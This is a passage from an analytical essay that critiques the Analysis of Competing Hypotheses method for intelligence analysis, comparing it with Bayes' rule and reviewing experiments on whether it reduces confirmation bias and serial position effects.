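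The guards raise the probability of nerve gas from 20% to 28%. An analyst who asks how probable nerve gas is, given the guards, will still mark them as inconsistent with it, because 28% is below 50%. But the probability is that low only because so few plants make nerve gas. If she reads "consistent" this way in every row, she will count the same low base rate against nerve gas once for every item of evidence.

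If the analyst asks only whether an item is compatible with each hypothesis, she will mark nearly every item as consistent with all of them and discard it as undiagnostic, because almost anything is possible under almost any hypothesis. If she asks whether the item resembles what she would expect, she is judging how probable it is by how typical it seems, which psychologists call representativeness. She would then treat the guards as evidence against fertiliser because she doesn't picture fertiliser plants as guarded, although most of them are.

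Two analysts who agree on every fact about the plant could therefore disagree about the marks, and they could not learn why by comparing their matrices. A single analyst could also change her reading from one row to the next without noticing.

### Pseudo-diagnosticity

Pseudo-diagnosticity is treating an item as evidence for one hypothesis without asking how probable it is under the other. *Insensitivity and Oversensitivity to Answer Diagnosticity in Hypothesis Testing* gives the example of a deluded patient who sees a police car in a busy street and concludes that the police are after her. She might well see a police car even if they were after someone else.

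Michael Doherty and three colleagues at Bowling Green State University named the error pseudodiagnosticity in 1979. In a follow-up experiment, Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981, *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*) asked psychology students to imagine that they had found a pot on the seabed. It had a wide mouth and a curved handle, and it came from either Coral Island or Shell Island, each of which had registered about 1,000 pots. Stickers covered the figures for how common each feature was on each island, and the students could peel off only two before deciding where the pot came from.

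On the first of four such problems, the stickers covered these numbers:

| Feature of the pot | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handle | 52% | 58% |

To form a likelihood ratio, a student had to peel off the two stickers for the same feature, one for each island. A student who instead peeled off both Coral stickers would find that most of Coral's pots had wide mouths and most had curved handles, and might conclude that the pot was from Coral, even though both features were more common on Shell. Only 20% of the 87 students in the control group chose a same-feature pair on the first problem. By the fourth, 67% were still choosing pairs that gave no likelihood ratio, yet all of them named an island.

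Doherty and colleagues told the students after each problem whether they had named the right island, and this feedback often reinforced the mistake of choosing an uninformative pair. All 41 control students who made this mistake on the third problem but happened to name the right island did so again on the fourth by choosing another uninformative pair. Another 80 students had to peel off a third sticker after the feedback, which guaranteed that they would see both numbers for one feature. The share of this group choosing a matching pair rose from 26% to 71% over the four problems, though many still could not explain why a matching pair was the right choice.

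Crupi and colleagues dispute that such choices are irrational. They analysed a common version of the task in which the experimenter reveals one percentage and the participant may ask for one more. In the pot example, suppose a student learns that 65% of Coral's pots have wide mouths. If she knows nothing about the other three percentages, she should treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each, an average of 50%. The odds that the pot is Coral's are then already 65 to 50, a probability of 57%.

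On these assumptions, asking about Coral's handles has a probability gain of 8.4 points, compared with 5.3 for either of Shell's numbers. The gain is larger because a very low number for Coral's handles would overturn her belief. If she thought Coral 60% likely and learned that only 10% of its pots had curved handles, the probability of Shell would rise to 77%. Learning that 90% of Shell's pots had wide mouths would raise it only to 55%.

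In a 1993 experiment by Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan, when the starting figure was 65%, 59% of participants asked for the second number about the same hypothesis, which is the better choice by this analysis. When the starting figure was 35%, 57% asked about the other hypothesis, which is the better choice in that case. Crupi and colleagues conclude only that these experiments failed to show that people are bad at judging diagnosticity, not that people are good at it.

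Their defence assumes that one percentage is no guide to the others. But pots from neighbouring islands are probably alike, as they were in the 1981 experiment, where the two figures for wide mouths were 61% and 66%. If wide mouths are common on Coral because they are common everywhere, then 65% is no reason to favour Coral, and the student needs Shell's number. Intelligence analysts often have the same problem, since a nerve gas plant and a pesticide plant have much in common.

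Filling in an ACH matrix row by row directly addresses pseudo-diagnosticity and may reduce it. In the experiment by Mandel and colleagues, analysts who used ACH rated the usefulness of evidence more in line with its probability gain than analysts who didn't use it.

### When the list of hypotheses changes

Considering every listed hypothesis doesn't help if an important one is missing. Suppose an analyst has listed only fertiliser and nerve gas, and learns that the plant's workers wear protective masks. Workers wear them at 10% of fertiliser plants and 90% of nerve gas plants, a ratio of 9 to 1 in favour of nerve gas. Starting from base rates of 50 to 20 in favour of fertiliser, she concludes that the plant is 78% likely to make nerve gas.

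A colleague then points out that the plant might make pesticide, and that workers wear masks at 90% of pesticide plants too. The masks still favour nerve gas over fertiliser by 9 to 1, but they don't distinguish nerve gas from pesticide. With the original base rates of 50% for fertiliser, 30% for pesticide and 20% for nerve gas, the probability of nerve gas is now only 36%. The masks' likelihood ratio for nerve gas against all the alternatives combined has fallen from 9 to 2.25.

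Adding a hypothesis can also make a useless item of evidence useful. The deliveries of phosphorus compounds were equally probable, at 90%, whether the plant made fertiliser, pesticide or nerve gas. But suppose someone suggests that the plant is an empty shell built to mislead foreign observers, and that only 5% of such shells would take these deliveries. The deliveries then favour each of the original hypotheses over the new one by 18 to 1.

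If the analyst removes the deliveries as undiagnostic in step 4 of ACH and someone later suggests the empty shell, the matrix will no longer contain her best evidence against that hypothesis. Heuer's separate list of discarded items is therefore worth rereading whenever the hypotheses change.

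## Counting inconsistent evidence, and where the count goes wrong

Heuer ranks hypotheses by the evidence against them because evidence that fits one hypothesis may also fit others, and because a single contrary item can be enough to reject a hypothesis. He argues this briefly in the chapter "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" and at more length in an earlier chapter of the same book, which the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published.

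### Evidence that fits several hypotheses

Heuer's example is the list of warning signs that analysts use to predict an attack. Many of these signs also fit a bluff, in which a government moves troops to pressure a neighbour without intending to fight. An analyst who suspects an attack can therefore find many of the signs without learning whether the government plans to attack or is bluffing.

Heuer's earlier chapter also cites an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule the sequence followed. They could propose other sequences, and he told them whether each one fitted the rule. Someone who suspected "ascending even numbers" might propose 8, 10, 14, hear that it fitted, and become more confident. But the rule was any three ascending numbers, so every sequence of ascending even numbers would fit.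 Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they thought they had found the rule.

Heuer is right that evidence of this kind proves nothing, but an analyst rarely has proof and needs to know how far each item should change her mind. An item that fits two hypotheses can still fit one much better.

The same evidence can support one hypothesis and count against another. If an attack and a bluff are the only possibilities, evidence that favours an attack by 4 to 1 counts against a bluff by the same ratio. An analyst who gives little weight to evidence for an attack is therefore giving little weight to evidence against a bluff, the kind of evidence Heuer wants her to look for.

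### Can one item refute a hypothesis?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that observations can refute a scientific theory but never confirm it. If a theory implies that we will observe something and we don't, the theory is false. *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) quotes a textbook in which Randolph Pherson, Heuer's later co-author, describes ACH as Popper's philosophy of science applied to intelligence.

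Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH misapplies Popper, whose point was about universal claims. A single black swan refutes "All swans are white", but most hypotheses in intelligence are about particular cases, such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon", and one contrary report can rarely rule them out. The sentence Heuer quotes from Wason to support his argument is also about what confirms or falsifies "a law".

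Some particular claims are easier to prove than to disprove. Inspectors could prove that a country had nerve gas by finding one stockpile, but they could search a hundred sites without proving that it had none.

In Bayes' rule, an item of evidence refutes a hypothesis if its likelihood under that hypothesis is zero. The hypothesis then has a probability of zero, and no other evidence can raise it. A low likelihood only makes the hypothesis less probable, and later evidence can reverse that. Suppose that an attack and a bluff start out equally probable, and a captured officer says that there are no plans to attack. If the chance of his saying this is 90% in a bluff and 20% before an attack (he may be lying, or nobody may have told him), the probability of an attack falls to 18%. Two further reports, each three times as likely before an attack as in a bluff, would raise it to 67%. An analyst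 who had crossed out "attack" after hearing the officer would have ruled out what was now the more probable hypothesis.

Heuer conceded in his earlier chapter that intelligence differs from Wason's experiment because an analyst's evidence usually has only a probabilistic connection with the hypotheses, so it can seldom eliminate one completely. He thought this weakened the conclusions she could draw from trying to eliminate hypotheses, but did not justify trying to confirm them instead. This is sensible advice on what to look for, because people tend to dismiss contrary evidence as unreliable or unimportant. But it doesn't justify counting only the contrary evidence once the analyst has gathered everything. If contrary evidence only makes a hypothesis less probable, she has no reason to ignore evidence that makes it more probable.

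Even if a single inconsistent item refuted a hypothesis, counting such items would not produce a ranking, because a hypothesis with one would be just as false as a hypothesis with five. If single items do not refute hypotheses, the ranking has to depend on the strength of the items as well as their number.

Niemoczynski adds that, for Popper, a theory that survives a test has only avoided refutation so far, and surviving doesn't make it likely to be true. He calls ACH an argument from ignorance, because it favours a hypothesis for having little evidence against it. This criticism is fair if people have tested some hypotheses harder than others. Suppose analysts have spent years looking for signs of an attack, and one of them suggested yesterday that the army is only on exercise. The exercise hypothesis may have no minuses only because nobody has looked for evidence against it yet.

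### When the count agrees with Bayes' rule

Counting minuses does give the right ranking if all of these conditions hold:

- Exactly one of the listed hypotheses is true, and all of them have the same base rate.
- The items of evidence are independent, given each hypothesis.
- Every cell marked "consistent" has the same likelihood, c.
- Every cell marked "inconsistent" has the same lower likelihood, d.

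If there are m items of evidence, a hypothesis with k minuses has m − k pluses. By Bayes' rule, its probability is proportional to the product of its likelihoods:

c^(m−k) × d^k = c^m × (d/c)^k

The term c^m is the same for every hypothesis, so only k matters. Each extra minus multiplies the probability by d/c, which is less than 1, so the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is the most probable.

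For example, if c is 0.8 and d is 0.2, each extra minus divides a hypothesis's probability relative to the others by four. In Heuer's Iraq matrix, with the double minus counted as two, "no retaliation" has four minuses, "major attack" has two and "minor attacks" has none. Their probabilities are then in the ratio 1 to 16 to 256, which gives "minor attacks" a probability of 94%.

The likelihoods can use a different c in each row, as long as all the pluses in a row share one value and a minus always reduces that value by the same factor.

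Under these conditions, counting pluses gives the same ranking as counting minuses, because every cell holds one or the other. In the Iraq matrix, minor attacks have six pluses, a major attack has four and no retaliation has three, the same order that counting minuses gives. Heuer's preference for contrary evidence can change the ranking only if the analyst leaves some cells neutral or uses marks of different strengths.

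### When "consistent" covers different likelihoods

Suppose an army has cancelled leave, called up reservists, moved fuel forward, set up field hospitals and brought bridging equipment to the border, and that each of these signs appears before 90% of attacks and in 40% of bluffs. None of them would be surprising in either case, so the analyst marks all five as consistent with both an attack and a bluff. Neither hypothesis has any inconsistent evidence, so the count is a tie.

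But each sign favours an attack by 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1. If the signs are independent, the five together favour an attack by 2.25⁵, or about 58 to 1. If an attack and a bluff were equally probable beforehand, the probability of an attack is now 98%.

Step 4 of ACH can make this mistake worse. Each of the five rows has the same mark under both hypotheses, so the rows appear to have no diagnostic value and the analyst removes them. She then learns that the country's ambassador has stayed at his post, which happens before 30% of attacks and in 60% of bluffs. She marks this as inconsistent with an attack, so "bluff" wins because it has no minuses and "attack" has one. By Bayes' rule, the six items together still favour an attack by about 29 to 1.

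Arithmetic gives some support for weighting minuses more heavily than pluses. A likelihood cannot be higher than 1, so if an analyst marks an item as consistent only when its likelihood is at least 50%, the likelihoods in two consistent cells of the same row can differ by at most 2 to 1. The likelihood in an inconsistent cell can be arbitrarily close to zero, so its ratio to a consistent cell has no such limit. One minus can therefore matter far more than one plus. But the small differences between pluses multiply across rows, and five rows that each favor the same hypothesis by 2 to 1 together favor it by 32 to 1.

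Mandel and colleagues give an example in which the count ignores evidence that mostly supports one hypothesis. An analyst rates five items of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Hypothesis A gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Only the negative ratings count, so B ranks higher, with −1 to A's −2, although four of the five items are highly consistent with A and only one is at all consistent with B.

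Checking this result against Bayes' rule requires converting the ratings to likelihoods. The table uses 0.9 for highly consistent, 0.7 for consistent, 0.5 for neutral, 0.3 for inconsistent and 0.1 for highly inconsistent. These values are invented, and other choices would be reasonable.

| Item | Rating for A | Likelihood under A | Rating for B | Likelihood under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
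| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| **ACH score or product** | **−2** | **0.066** | **−1** | **0.026** |

On these figures the evidence favours A by 2.5 to 1, the opposite of the ACH result. But if "highly inconsistent" meant a likelihood of 0.01, the evidence would favour B by 4 to 1 and the ACH result would be right. Which hypothesis the evidence favours therefore depends on how close the fifth item comes to refuting A, and a rating of −2 doesn't specify that.

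Minuses can also differ in strength. Suppose one item is 20 times less probable under "attack" than under "bluff", and two others are each half as probable under "bluff" as under "attack". "Attack" has one minus and "bluff" has two, so the count favours an attack. By Bayes' rule, the evidence favours a bluff by 20 to 4, or 5 to 1. If the analyst used the PARC software and marked the strongest item "very inconsistent", that rating would count double, which would only make the scores equal. To have its proper weight, the item would have to count more than four times as much as each of the others.

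Heuer would reply that he called the count a rough ranking and told analysts to judge how much each item matters. This defends his book better than it defends the software, which adds up the ratings for the analyst. To correct the count, an analyst has to ask how probable each item is under each hypothesis. If she can answer that, she can compare the likelihoods directly and doesn't need the count.

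### Base rates

Suppose that only 5% of mobilisations like this one have led to an attack, and that the analyst's only item of evidence favours an attack by 5:1. She marks it as consistent with an attack and inconsistent with a bluff, so the count favours an attack. But the odds of an attack have risen only from 1:19 to 5:19, a probability of about 21%. An attack would be more probable than a bluff only if the evidence favoured it by more than 19:1.

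Mandel and colleagues object that ACH does nothing to ensure that analysts consider base rates. Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, discuss an earlier version of the objection by Frank Stech and Christopher Elsaesser of the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation. In Stech and Elsaesser's example, analysts detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and conclude that the country is probably enriching uranium for a nuclear programme. They forget that krypton is also useful for finding leaks in pipelines, so a country with a large oil industry may well have it for that reason.

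Suppose analysts would detect krypton in 90% of such countries with an enrichment programme and 60% of those without. If 5% of the countries have a programme, finding krypton in one raises the probability that it has a programme to only about 7%. The analysts in the example overlooked both how common krypton is without enrichment and how rare enrichment is.

Pope and Jøsang think Stech and Elsaesser interpreted Heuer too narrowly. They believe Heuer leaves open whether an analyst should judge the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence or the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. Heuer's optional numbers are clearly likelihoods, but an analyst who uses them still needs a base rate to find the probability of the hypothesis. Pope and Jøsang ask analysts for a base rate in their own version of the method, but Heuer's eight steps don't include one.

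A defender of ACH could answer that the analyst can enter the base rate as a row. Heuer defines evidence broadly enough to include how a government usually behaves, so the analyst could add "only one mobilisation in twenty has led to an attack" and mark it as inconsistent with an attack. This is legitimate because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by each likelihood ratio, and the order doesn't matter.

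It is hard to decide how much weight to give the row. A single minus for the base rate would tie "attack" with "bluff", which has one minus for the 5 to 1 evidence, even though a bluff is nearly four times as probable. A double minus would put the two in the right order. But the analyst has to think of adding the row, and Dhami and colleagues found that analysts who used ACH were less likely to use base rates than those who didn't.

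### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose an informant says the army has set a date for the invasion, and his report favours an attack by 3 to 1. Two agencies have interviewed him, and each sends its own report without naming him. The analyst enters both reports, giving "bluff" two minuses. If she multiplies the likelihood ratios, she gets 9 to 1. Starting from even odds, she would put the probability of an attack at 90% when it should be 75%.

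Replacing the count with naive Bayes doesn't solve this problem, because naive Bayes treats the two reports as independent. The analyst still has to find out that they share a source and enter them as one item. If the agencies questioned the man separately, the second interview may add some evidence, because he might have contradicted himself. She could then give it a ratio of, say, 1.2 to 1, which brings the combined ratio to 3.6 to 1 and the probability to 78%.

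Dependence is harder to notice when the items look different. The five signs of mobilisation favoured an attack by 58 to 1 when treated as independent. But suppose the government stages a complete mobilisation in 40% of bluffs and shows none of the five signs in the other 60%. Each sign still appears in 40% of bluffs, but all five now appear together in 40% of bluffs, compared with only 1% if they were independent. If the signs are still independent before an attack, all five appear before 59% of attacks, so together they favour an attack by only about 1.5 to 1.

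In this case the tie in the ACH matrix is closer to the truth than odds of 58 to 1. The analyst ignored both the fact that each sign favoured an attack and the connection between the signs. These two mistakes happened to cancel out, but she can't count on that in other cases.

Deception creates the same problem. A government that knows which signs foreign analysts watch for can supply all of them at once. Rechecking the key sources, as in Heuer's sixth step, gives some protection against both deception and the duplicated informant.

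### Inference to the best explanation

Niemoczynski, writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that analysts should look for the hypothesis that best explains all the evidence, rather than the least refuted one. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, or abduction. If you find a few white beans on a table and a bag of white beans nearby, you infer that they came from the bag. A burglar could have brought them from somewhere else, but that explains the scene less well.

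His alternative to ACH is an "abductive hypothesis matrix". The analyst rates how well each hypothesis fits each item of evidence, from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong), and chooses the hypothesis with the highest total.

He illustrates the method with an invented case about whether India is testing nuclear weapons. The evidence consists of:

- seismic signals that could have come from an underground test
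- no detectable radioactive isotopes
- more construction at known test sites
- reports of covert operations that may be linked to testing
- a history of seismic events in the region
- geologists' opinion that the signals could be natural or nuclear

"Concealed testing" gets 20 points, "natural seismic activity" 15 and "no testing" 11. According to Niemoczynski, ACH would instead choose natural seismic activity, because two items of evidence count against it and three count against each of the others.

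Adding up the fit corrects one fault in Heuer's rule, because evidence in favour of a hypothesis now counts. This would have helped with the five signs of mobilisation, which fit an attack better than a bluff. But the new matrix leaves out base rates, and an item that appears twice still counts twice. The matrix also tends to favour hypotheses that someone is hiding the evidence, because they fit well whenever evidence is missing.

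The example is weak support for the new method. Natural activity cannot be more probable than "no testing", because if the signals are natural and India is not testing, "no testing" is also true. Yet both methods rank natural activity higher. Niemoczynski gives the totals without the ratings behind them, so a reader can't see which three items he counted against concealed testing. The absence of isotopes should not be one of them if India could have contained them underground. Heuer made this point about India's real tests in 1998. Niemoczynski leaves the question of whether his matrix works in practice to future research.

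### When the true hypothesis is missing

Niemoczynski quotes a definition of abduction by the philosopher Igor Douven, which allows us to accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough, since the best of several bad explanations may still be bad. Neither Niemoczynski's matrix nor Heuer's count includes this condition, so both select a best hypothesis whether or not any of the hypotheses is true.

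Suppose the army is mobilising to put down a revolt at home, but the analyst has listed only an attack and a bluff. Several units have moved away from the border and towards the capital. The probability of seeing all her evidence is 2% if the army is planning an attack, 1% if it is bluffing and 50% if it is putting down a revolt. Starting from even odds between an attack and a bluff, she concludes that an attack is 67% likely. If she had included a revolt with a base rate of 10%, and divided the other 90% equally between an attack and a bluff, the probability of an attack would have been 14% and that of a revolt 79%.

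Her government would have prepared for a war when it should have prepared for a revolt in a neighboring country. Bayes' rule could not have prevented this mistake, because it only divides the probability among the hypotheses she gives it.

If every column of the matrix has many minuses, the analyst should suspect that the true hypothesis is not on her list. She will miss this warning if she looks only at which column has the fewest. But a low likelihood under every hypothesis doesn't prove that one is missing, because any sufficiently detailed set of facts would have been improbable in advance.

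In other cases, the matrix shows no sign of a problem. If the rebels held towns along the border, the army would move towards the border, and the evidence would fit an attack almost as well as a revolt. The "attack" column would then have hardly any minuses.

The analyst could add a column for "none of the above" and give it a base rate, so that the hypotheses she has thought of don't get all the probability. But she would have trouble filling in the column, because she can't say how probable the evidence is under a hypothesis she hasn't specified.

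Heuer's solution is to put more work into the list. In his earlier chapter, he recommends approaching the problem from the details of the situation, from general theories about how states behave, and from comparisons with past cases. An analyst who looked up the country's previous mobilisations might find that some had been against rebels.

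## Tests of whether ACH reduces confirmation bias

Even with a faulty count, ACH could be worth using if it made analysts less biased. Heuer's main claim was that it would stop them from favouring the answer they started with. Psychologists began to test this directly in 2004. Some studied how people interpreted new evidence, some which questions they asked, and some how they added up evidence that someone else had already rated.

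### Belief and the weight of new evidence

The first direct test came from the MITRE Corporation. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) recruited 24 volunteers from a large research and development company. Twelve had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of 9.5 years. The same four researchers published the study again in 2008 with Lehner's name first, so citations of "Cheikes 2004" and "Lehner 2008" refer to the same experiment.

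The volunteers had to explain an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. Nobody has ever established the cause conclusively. The US Navy had considered three explanations:

- The crew rammed the bags of powder into the gun too fast or too far, and the impact set them off.
- Friction built up static electricity, and a spark lit the powder.
- The gun captain hid an incendiary device among the bags.

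All 24 participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15. After each round, they divided 100 points among the explanations to show how likely they thought each one was. Twelve participants, chosen at random, first took a tutorial on ACH, then filled in a matrix as they read, rating each item against every explanation from −2 to +2. The other 12 filled in the same matrix only after they had read all the evidence.

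The researchers chose the evidence so that ramming and sabotage would look best at first. The first two rounds contained no evidence against any explanation. By the end, the researchers rated two items as evidence against friction, four against ramming and five against sabotage, so an unbiased reader should have moved towards friction. The ACH group's average for friction rose from 23 points to 32, while the other group's fell from 30 to 28.5. However, ramming still led in both groups, and individuals varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance: one person took 42 points away from friction, and another added 40. Many participants also disagreed with the researchers about what the evidence meant, so they had no reason to move towards friction.

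Cheikes and colleagues measured confirmation bias by correlating people's confidence in an explanation with how strongly they rated the next round's evidence as supporting it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. People rarely reversed the meaning of an item, and only 14 of 984 ratings had the opposite sign to the researchers' own. Instead, they tended to overrate the strength of evidence for an explanation they already favoured, giving it a 2 instead of a 1.

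ACH had one clear effect, on items that the researchers considered irrelevant to an explanation. When people without ACH treated such an item as relevant, they usually saw it as support (61 times out of 78). People with ACH treated irrelevant items as relevant at least as often, but saw support only 53 times out of 101. ACH removed a general tendency to see support, which is an improvement of a kind. This isn't a reduction in confirmation bias, because people had that tendency whether or not they favoured the explanation.

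A benefit against confirmation bias appeared only when the researchers separated people with experience of intelligence analysis from people without it.

| Correlation between confidence and later ratings | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of intelligence analysis | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| No such experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

Cheikes and colleagues concluded that ACH substantially reduced confirmation bias among inexperienced people but did not reduce it among experienced analysts. The result for analysts is discouraging because the method was designed for them, and the result for inexperienced people is weaker than it looks.

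The 0.77 comes from five people. The researchers counted them as 45 observations because each person supplied nine pairs of numbers (three explanations in each of three rounds). But nine answers from one person are less informative than answers from nine people, especially when the confidence points have to add up to 100. A rough recalculation that allows for this puts the gap between 0.77 and 0.19 at between one and three standard errors, depending on how much the nine pairs overlap. Researchers usually want at least two before they rule out chance. The researchers also had not planned this comparison. They had not selected people for their experience, and described the even split as "fortuitous".

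Another problem is that the ACH group rated the evidence while reading it, whereas the other group rated it after reaching a final conclusion. If that conclusion influenced the ratings, the correlation without ACH would be too high, and ACH would appear to help when only the timing had made a difference. Cheikes and colleagues found no sign of this, but they checked only the experienced participants, for whom ACH had made no difference. The check therefore left out the five people whose ratings produced the 0.77.

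The correlation may also reflect differences in which kinds of evidence participants trust, rather than bias. A participant who finds psychological evidence more persuasive than physical tests will probably favour sabotage after the first round and also rate psychological evidence highly in the third. Confidence and later ratings would then be correlated across participants even if their early beliefs had no influence on how they read the evidence. To rule this out, an experimenter has to assign the initial beliefs at random.

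### Experiments that gave people a bias

Convertino and colleagues came closer to this in *The CACHE Study* (2008), which used a version of ACH software for groups. They biased participants towards one hypothesis or another and put them in nine groups of three. Some groups had members with the same bias, some had members with different biases, and some were groups in name only, whose members worked alone. Everyone then received balanced evidence. People who worked alone or in mixed groups lost much of their initial bias, while people in like-minded groups became more biased.

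Because everyone used ACH, the experiment cannot show whether ACH reduced the bias. Balanced evidence might have reduced it even in people who didn't use a matrix. The experiment does suggest that ACH is not enough to protect a group from the bias when its members already agree, though this finding is tentative because there were only nine groups, divided among three conditions. Heuer's advice to bring together colleagues from different backgrounds fits the result well, but a team can follow that advice without using the rest of the method.

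Kretz and colleagues (2012, 2013) studied judgement biases in 27 engineers using a game about forensic investigation, and also induced the bias first. Even if the researchers had divided the participants into only two groups, they would have missed a medium-sized benefit about three times in four, so failing to find one would mean little. Finding a benefit would not have shown whether trained analysts working on their own subjects would benefit too.

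Dhami and colleagues made a broader objection in 2019 that also applies to the MITRE experiment: the researchers created the bias and then tested whether ACH removed it. This is a reasonable way to find out whether ACH can work, but working analysts may not have the bias that was induced in the laboratory.

### The order in which evidence arrives

The order of the evidence makes no difference in Bayes' rule, but it often affects people's judgements. In a primacy effect, early evidence has more influence than it should, and in a recency effect, late evidence does. Psychologists call both serial position effects. They matter in intelligence work because analysts can't choose when reports arrive.

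Cheikes and colleagues interpreted the persistence of early beliefs in their experiment as a primacy effect, which was unexpected because most earlier research had found recency effects. They suggested that earlier experimenters had used too little evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn, for example, whose 1992 work is the standard reference, varied only two critical items. In 1997 Adelman and others found both effects with an Army air defence task, depending on whether the situation let people explain away the later evidence.

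Everyone in the MITRE experiment received the rounds of evidence in the same order, so primacy bias (giving too much weight to whatever came first) would have looked the same as confirmation bias. The researcher Martha Whitesmith argues that the result fits primacy better. Rereading the evidence in reverse order might correct primacy bias, but an analyst with confirmation bias would still interpret everything in favour of her belief.

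In 2016, Whitesmith tested whether ACH reduces both faults. She published the experiment in an article in 2019 and again in *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020), a chapter of her book on cognitive bias in intelligence analysis. Her scenario was a disguised version of the intelligence on Saddam Hussein's biological and nuclear weapons that the United States used to justify invading Iraq in 2003. She took most of the details from an official American review of the intelligence failure. The case suited the test because many people had blamed confirmation bias for the failure.

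Her calculations assumed that each participant initially considered two hypotheses equally likely. Participants judged how credible each piece of information was and how strongly it favored one hypothesis over the other. The comparison group did not use ACH, while the ACH group used the version that the Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis, a British government office, was then teaching to the intelligence agencies.

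ACH made no statistically significant difference to any of the three outcomes that Whitesmith examined:

- the share of people who showed serial position effects
- the share who showed confirmation bias
- how much confirmation bias affected the analysis

People's judgements of credibility depended most on whether a source might be lying. The British version of ACH included these judgements in the matrix but not in the final score, so a participant could record that an informant was probably a fraud without changing the result.

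How much to make of the null result depends on the size of the experiment. A reader's notes on Hypothesis (2024), a service for annotating web pages, give the sample as seven people from British intelligence and 39 staff and students of King's College London. Whitesmith calculated the chance that her experiment would detect a real effect, measured in standard deviations:

| Size of the true effect | Chance of detecting it |
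|---|---|
| 0.8 (large) | 78% |
| 0.5 (medium) | 45% |
| 0.3 (fairly small) | 23% |

She pointed out that several well-known studies of these biases also had fewer than 50 participants, and that this alone did not make them too weak. That is true if the effect is large. Her experiment is therefore fair evidence that ACH doesn't have a large benefit, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether ACH has a small one.

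*Predicting Serial Position Effects*, the next chapter of Whitesmith's book, combines the results of earlier experiments. She concludes that the amount of information, the need to recall it from memory, accountability and the type of information probably all influence serial position effects. If memory is part of the problem, a written matrix might help because it keeps the first and last reports on the same page. But any other written list of the evidence might help too, even one without ratings or a count.

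### Choosing which questions to ask

An analyst can also show bias before reading any evidence, by asking only for what would support her belief. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2020) examined this with 191 law students. The students read about a crime with one main suspect and could then ask six questions from a list of 24. Half of the listed questions could produce incriminating information and half exonerating. Some students had first learned about ACH, and the others about cognitive biases in general.

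Maegherman and colleagues expected ACH to make the students more willing to look for evidence of innocence, but both groups asked more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him. Both also rated the exonerating evidence as more important and thought him less likely to be guilty after hearing the answers. The groups did not differ in how likely they thought he was to be guilty, before or after hearing them.

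So ACH had no bias to reduce in this experiment, because the students without ACH were already looking for evidence against the leading hypothesis, as Heuer recommends. Their legal training may explain this, since criminal courts start from the presumption of innocence. The general warning about biases that they received may also have helped. Maegherman and colleagues would have needed another group with no warning to find out whether ACH and the warning had both reduced bias.

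Only about a third of the students who had learned about ACH reported using the matrix, and they rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100 on average. If the matrix helps only the people who fill it in, the average difference between the groups is a third of the benefit to each user, and an experiment needs nine times as many people to detect it as it would if everyone used the matrix. A defender of ACH could fairly say that most of these students never tried the method's central tool. The result is still relevant to an agency that trains its analysts in ACH, because some of them will skip the matrix too.

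### Adding up the evidence

ACH's rule and its table are also meant to stop people from counting only the evidence that favours a hypothesis. Dhami and co-authors (2024) tested the table on its own in the first of two studies, with 161 students and staff at a British university. Their average age was 20, and 90% were women.

Each problem had two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, and the researchers had already marked each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. Some people saw the marks in the usual ACH matrix, which has a column for each hypothesis. Others saw a matrix with a row for each hypothesis, and the rest read a paragraph about each hypothesis. The researchers designed one problem so that people would choose hypothesis A if they counted only the supporting evidence, but B if they counted the contrary evidence, either alone or together with the supporting evidence.

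| Layout | Chose A (supporting evidence alone) | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| ACH matrix, hypotheses in columns | 34 (62%) | 21 (38%) |
| Matrix with hypotheses in rows | 20 (39%) | 31 (61%) |
| Paragraphs of text | 37 (67%) | 18 (33%) |

The ACH matrix did only slightly better than ordinary text, and the sideways matrix did clearly better than both. The ACH layout also did not make people more attentive to the credibility of the evidence. In another pair of problems, a change in credibility should have moved people from A to B, and between 75% and 78% of those who had chosen A switched under every layout.

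Dhami and co-authors suggest that the sideways matrix is easier because eyes move more easily from side to side than up and down, and because readers can take in one hypothesis at a time. The second reason can't be enough by itself, since the text paragraphs also covered one hypothesis at a time and produced the worst results.

A single choice between two answers is a crude measure of how someone reasons, because a person who guessed had an even chance of choosing A and appearing biased. To reduce this problem, the researchers asked people to explain their choices and had the explanations coded without reference to the answers. The explanations mostly matched the classification, although those of 37 people were missing or too unclear to use.

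The finding also applies only to drawing a conclusion (step 5 of Heuer's procedure), because the participants received finished ratings and did not have to rate the evidence row by row (step 3). An analyst might do best to rate the evidence in Heuer's layout and then swap the table's rows and columns before drawing a conclusion, but the study did not test this combination.

### How biased are analysts to begin with?

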